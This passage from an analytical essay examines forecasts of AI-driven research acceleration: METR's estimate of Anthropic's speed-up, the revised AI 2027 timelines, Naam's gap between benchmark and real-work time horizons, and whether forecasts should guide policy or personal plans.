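| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before, so its progress was about twice as fast. The 95% interval for that speedup covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 times comes mostly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. This is the same problem with scales that Lewis raised, because METR has to assume that a point on the index represents the same improvement at the top of the scale as lower down.

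METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make comparisons with competitors' models misleading. The public evidence doesn't show which is right. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes any later period look fast.

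The unreleased models continue the steeper line, which now makes it harder to argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could have reached that conclusion. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts unreleased and public models on the same timeline.

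METR's estimate of AI's role is much less certain. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and made an informed guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In late 2025 other factors probably mattered more. Staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said that people used to skip ideas that took a day or two to code and now try far more of them. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

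There are still good reasons to take the finding seriously. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team hadn't expected a large acceleration, so it wasn't confirming a view it already held. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic's own figures were also close to METR's. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that in the private version of that report, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

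That small difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Cotra reads the November findings as showing that Anthropic has now crossed it. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" cross it.

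### The 4% surprise

Five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues turned its two main figures into one, the acceleration that AI alone causes. They estimated it at 1.7. If AI supplies 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the calculation is

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74.$$

The figure is $1.4^{0.8} \approx 1.3$ with the estimate that includes all developers, and about 1.2 or 2.4 with the ends of METR's plausible range.

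In *AI 2027*, the speed-up from AI reaches 1.7 in April 2027, about 24 months after publication. The world reached that level in November 2026, after about 19 months, so on this measure it moved roughly 1.3 times as fast as the story. In August, the same authors' average across all their measures had been 70% to 90% of the story's pace. The speed-up from AI was behind the story in February and is now the measure furthest ahead, a change that a single ratio for the whole story hides.

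In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. To raise that chance to 50%, METR's evidence would have to be at least 24 times as likely if the acceleration was that large as if it was smaller. The evidence is hardly that strong, since METR would not be surprised by an overall figure of 1.3. A forecaster who trusted the August model should therefore have concluded that METR's central estimate was probably too high.

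Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that the model was wrong. I think that is the better reading, since many of its inputs were intuitive guesses and METR had looked at the company itself. But it makes the model a weaker guide to what happens next, and one of the new forecasts still comes from it. They kept the simulated futures that happened to match an acceleration of 1.7 in November and discarded the rest. In the futures that remained, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. They also used several simpler methods:

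| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple feedback model | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

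Some of these could be too slow, because they leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research. Davidson's model could be too fast, because it gives 2027 only if better software alone can keep the feedback going, and economists of AI research disagree about whether it can. Nearly every row depends on data from Anthropic, so if the company's recent progress is unusual, or its staff exaggerate how much AI helps, most of the dates are too early.

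All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, on the condition described above. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. They reached no firm conclusion about why the old model had failed.

Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and worried that some people were overreacting. If nobody slows development, Mowshowitz would still be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects it to take much longer.

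### Twelve minutes of real work

Naam argues that all these forecasts rely on the wrong measurements. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their AIs do on work inside the companies, and on 21 November Naam compared it with extrapolations of METR's time horizons. The extrapolations convert each model's ECI score into a horizon. For the same models, at 80% success, they gave horizons 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

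The extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which is about 9 minutes.

The extrapolation accounts for part of the gap. METR's latest measurement, a working week at 50% success, corresponds to perhaps 7 to 10 hours at 80% success, well below 26.7 hours. But 7 hours is still 35 times as long as 12 minutes, so most of the gap remains.

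The 80% level exaggerates such gaps, however. Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks people give an AI at work are impossible, perhaps because the request is mistaken or necessary information is missing. Suppose that 15% are impossible whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the AI must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With METR's formula and the slope of 0.6 used earlier, that makes the 80% horizon five times shorter. If 19% are impossible, it is 32 times shorter, which is almost the whole of Naam's gap with OpenAI. If more than 20% are impossible, there is no 80% horizon at all. These shares are hypothetical, but they show that a small change in the share of impossible tasks can affect the 80% horizon more than a large change in the AI's ability. The 50% horizon would be a much steadier basis for the comparison.

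The gap's effect on a forecast date depends on whether the gap stays constant. If horizons in real work grew as fast as METR's, doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 35, or about 5.1 doublings, would put them about 18 months behind METR's. A forecaster whose threshold describes real work would have to add that delay, unless the threshold already allows for it, as Lifland's ten-year threshold was meant to.

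Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply. If that continues, the dates will slip by much more than 18 months. But the data cover only four months at one company. Employees may also hand over harder work as the AI improves, which would hold the measured horizon down. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would avoid that problem.

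The comparison doesn't change Lifland and Kokotajlo's good grade for time horizons, because they predicted and graded scores on METR's tests. But it weakens the inference from those scores to the story's events, which depend on what AI can do inside a company. It doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, because METR measured how fast scores on well-specified tasks were rising, while Naam looked at how long a task AI can reliably finish in messier work at two other companies. Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of those two companies. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and Naam calls on it to do so.

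An AI that is reliable only for 12-minute tasks, and fails half the time on day-long ones, could still speed up research a good deal if researchers can quickly tell its good results from its bad ones. It isn't worth using on day-long tasks that take as long to check as to do, so the share of work inside AI companies that is quick to check matters as much as the time horizon.

### Should anyone act on these forecasts?

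titotal's quarrel with *AI 2027* was partly about what people did with it. They didn't object to rough models as such, but to people treating them as rigorous research and basing life decisions on them. The scenario's authors replied that everyone has to make decisions about the future somehow, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone.

Events since then partly support each side. Lifland's forecast for the automation of coding went from 2030 to early 2032 and then to 2027 or earlier within 19 months. Someone who chose a long degree in January 2026 because of his forecast would have had reason to regret it by November. His judgement didn't obviously improve on the models either. In 2025 he twice moved a model's date later by more than a year, and if the November forecast is right, both adjustments went in the wrong direction. Mowshowitz, who relied largely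 on what the AI companies said about their own progress, was less surprised by METR's findings than the forecasters with a detailed model were. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.

But the model did make the surprise measurable. Because the forecasters had written down a probability below 4%, they could see within days that something was wrong and say so publicly. Someone relying on judgement alone could more easily have decided that a doubling was roughly what they had expected. Having a model therefore helps people correct a forecast, although it doesn't make the next one accurate.

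Lifland and colleagues want their forecast to change policy. They call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. Their case doesn't depend on the dates being right, and disagreement about the danger can matter more to that decision than disagreement about the curve. Someone who sees only a 20% chance of superhuman AI before 2029, but thinks companies couldn't control it, might support a pause as firmly as someone who expects it next year. A person who thinks companies could control it might oppose a pause even if they put the chance at 90%.

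Mowshowitz and titotal view 2027 differently, but their advice on personal plans is similar. Mowshowitz rejects plans that work only if the crucial events come after 2027, as well as plans that assume they happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they take longer.
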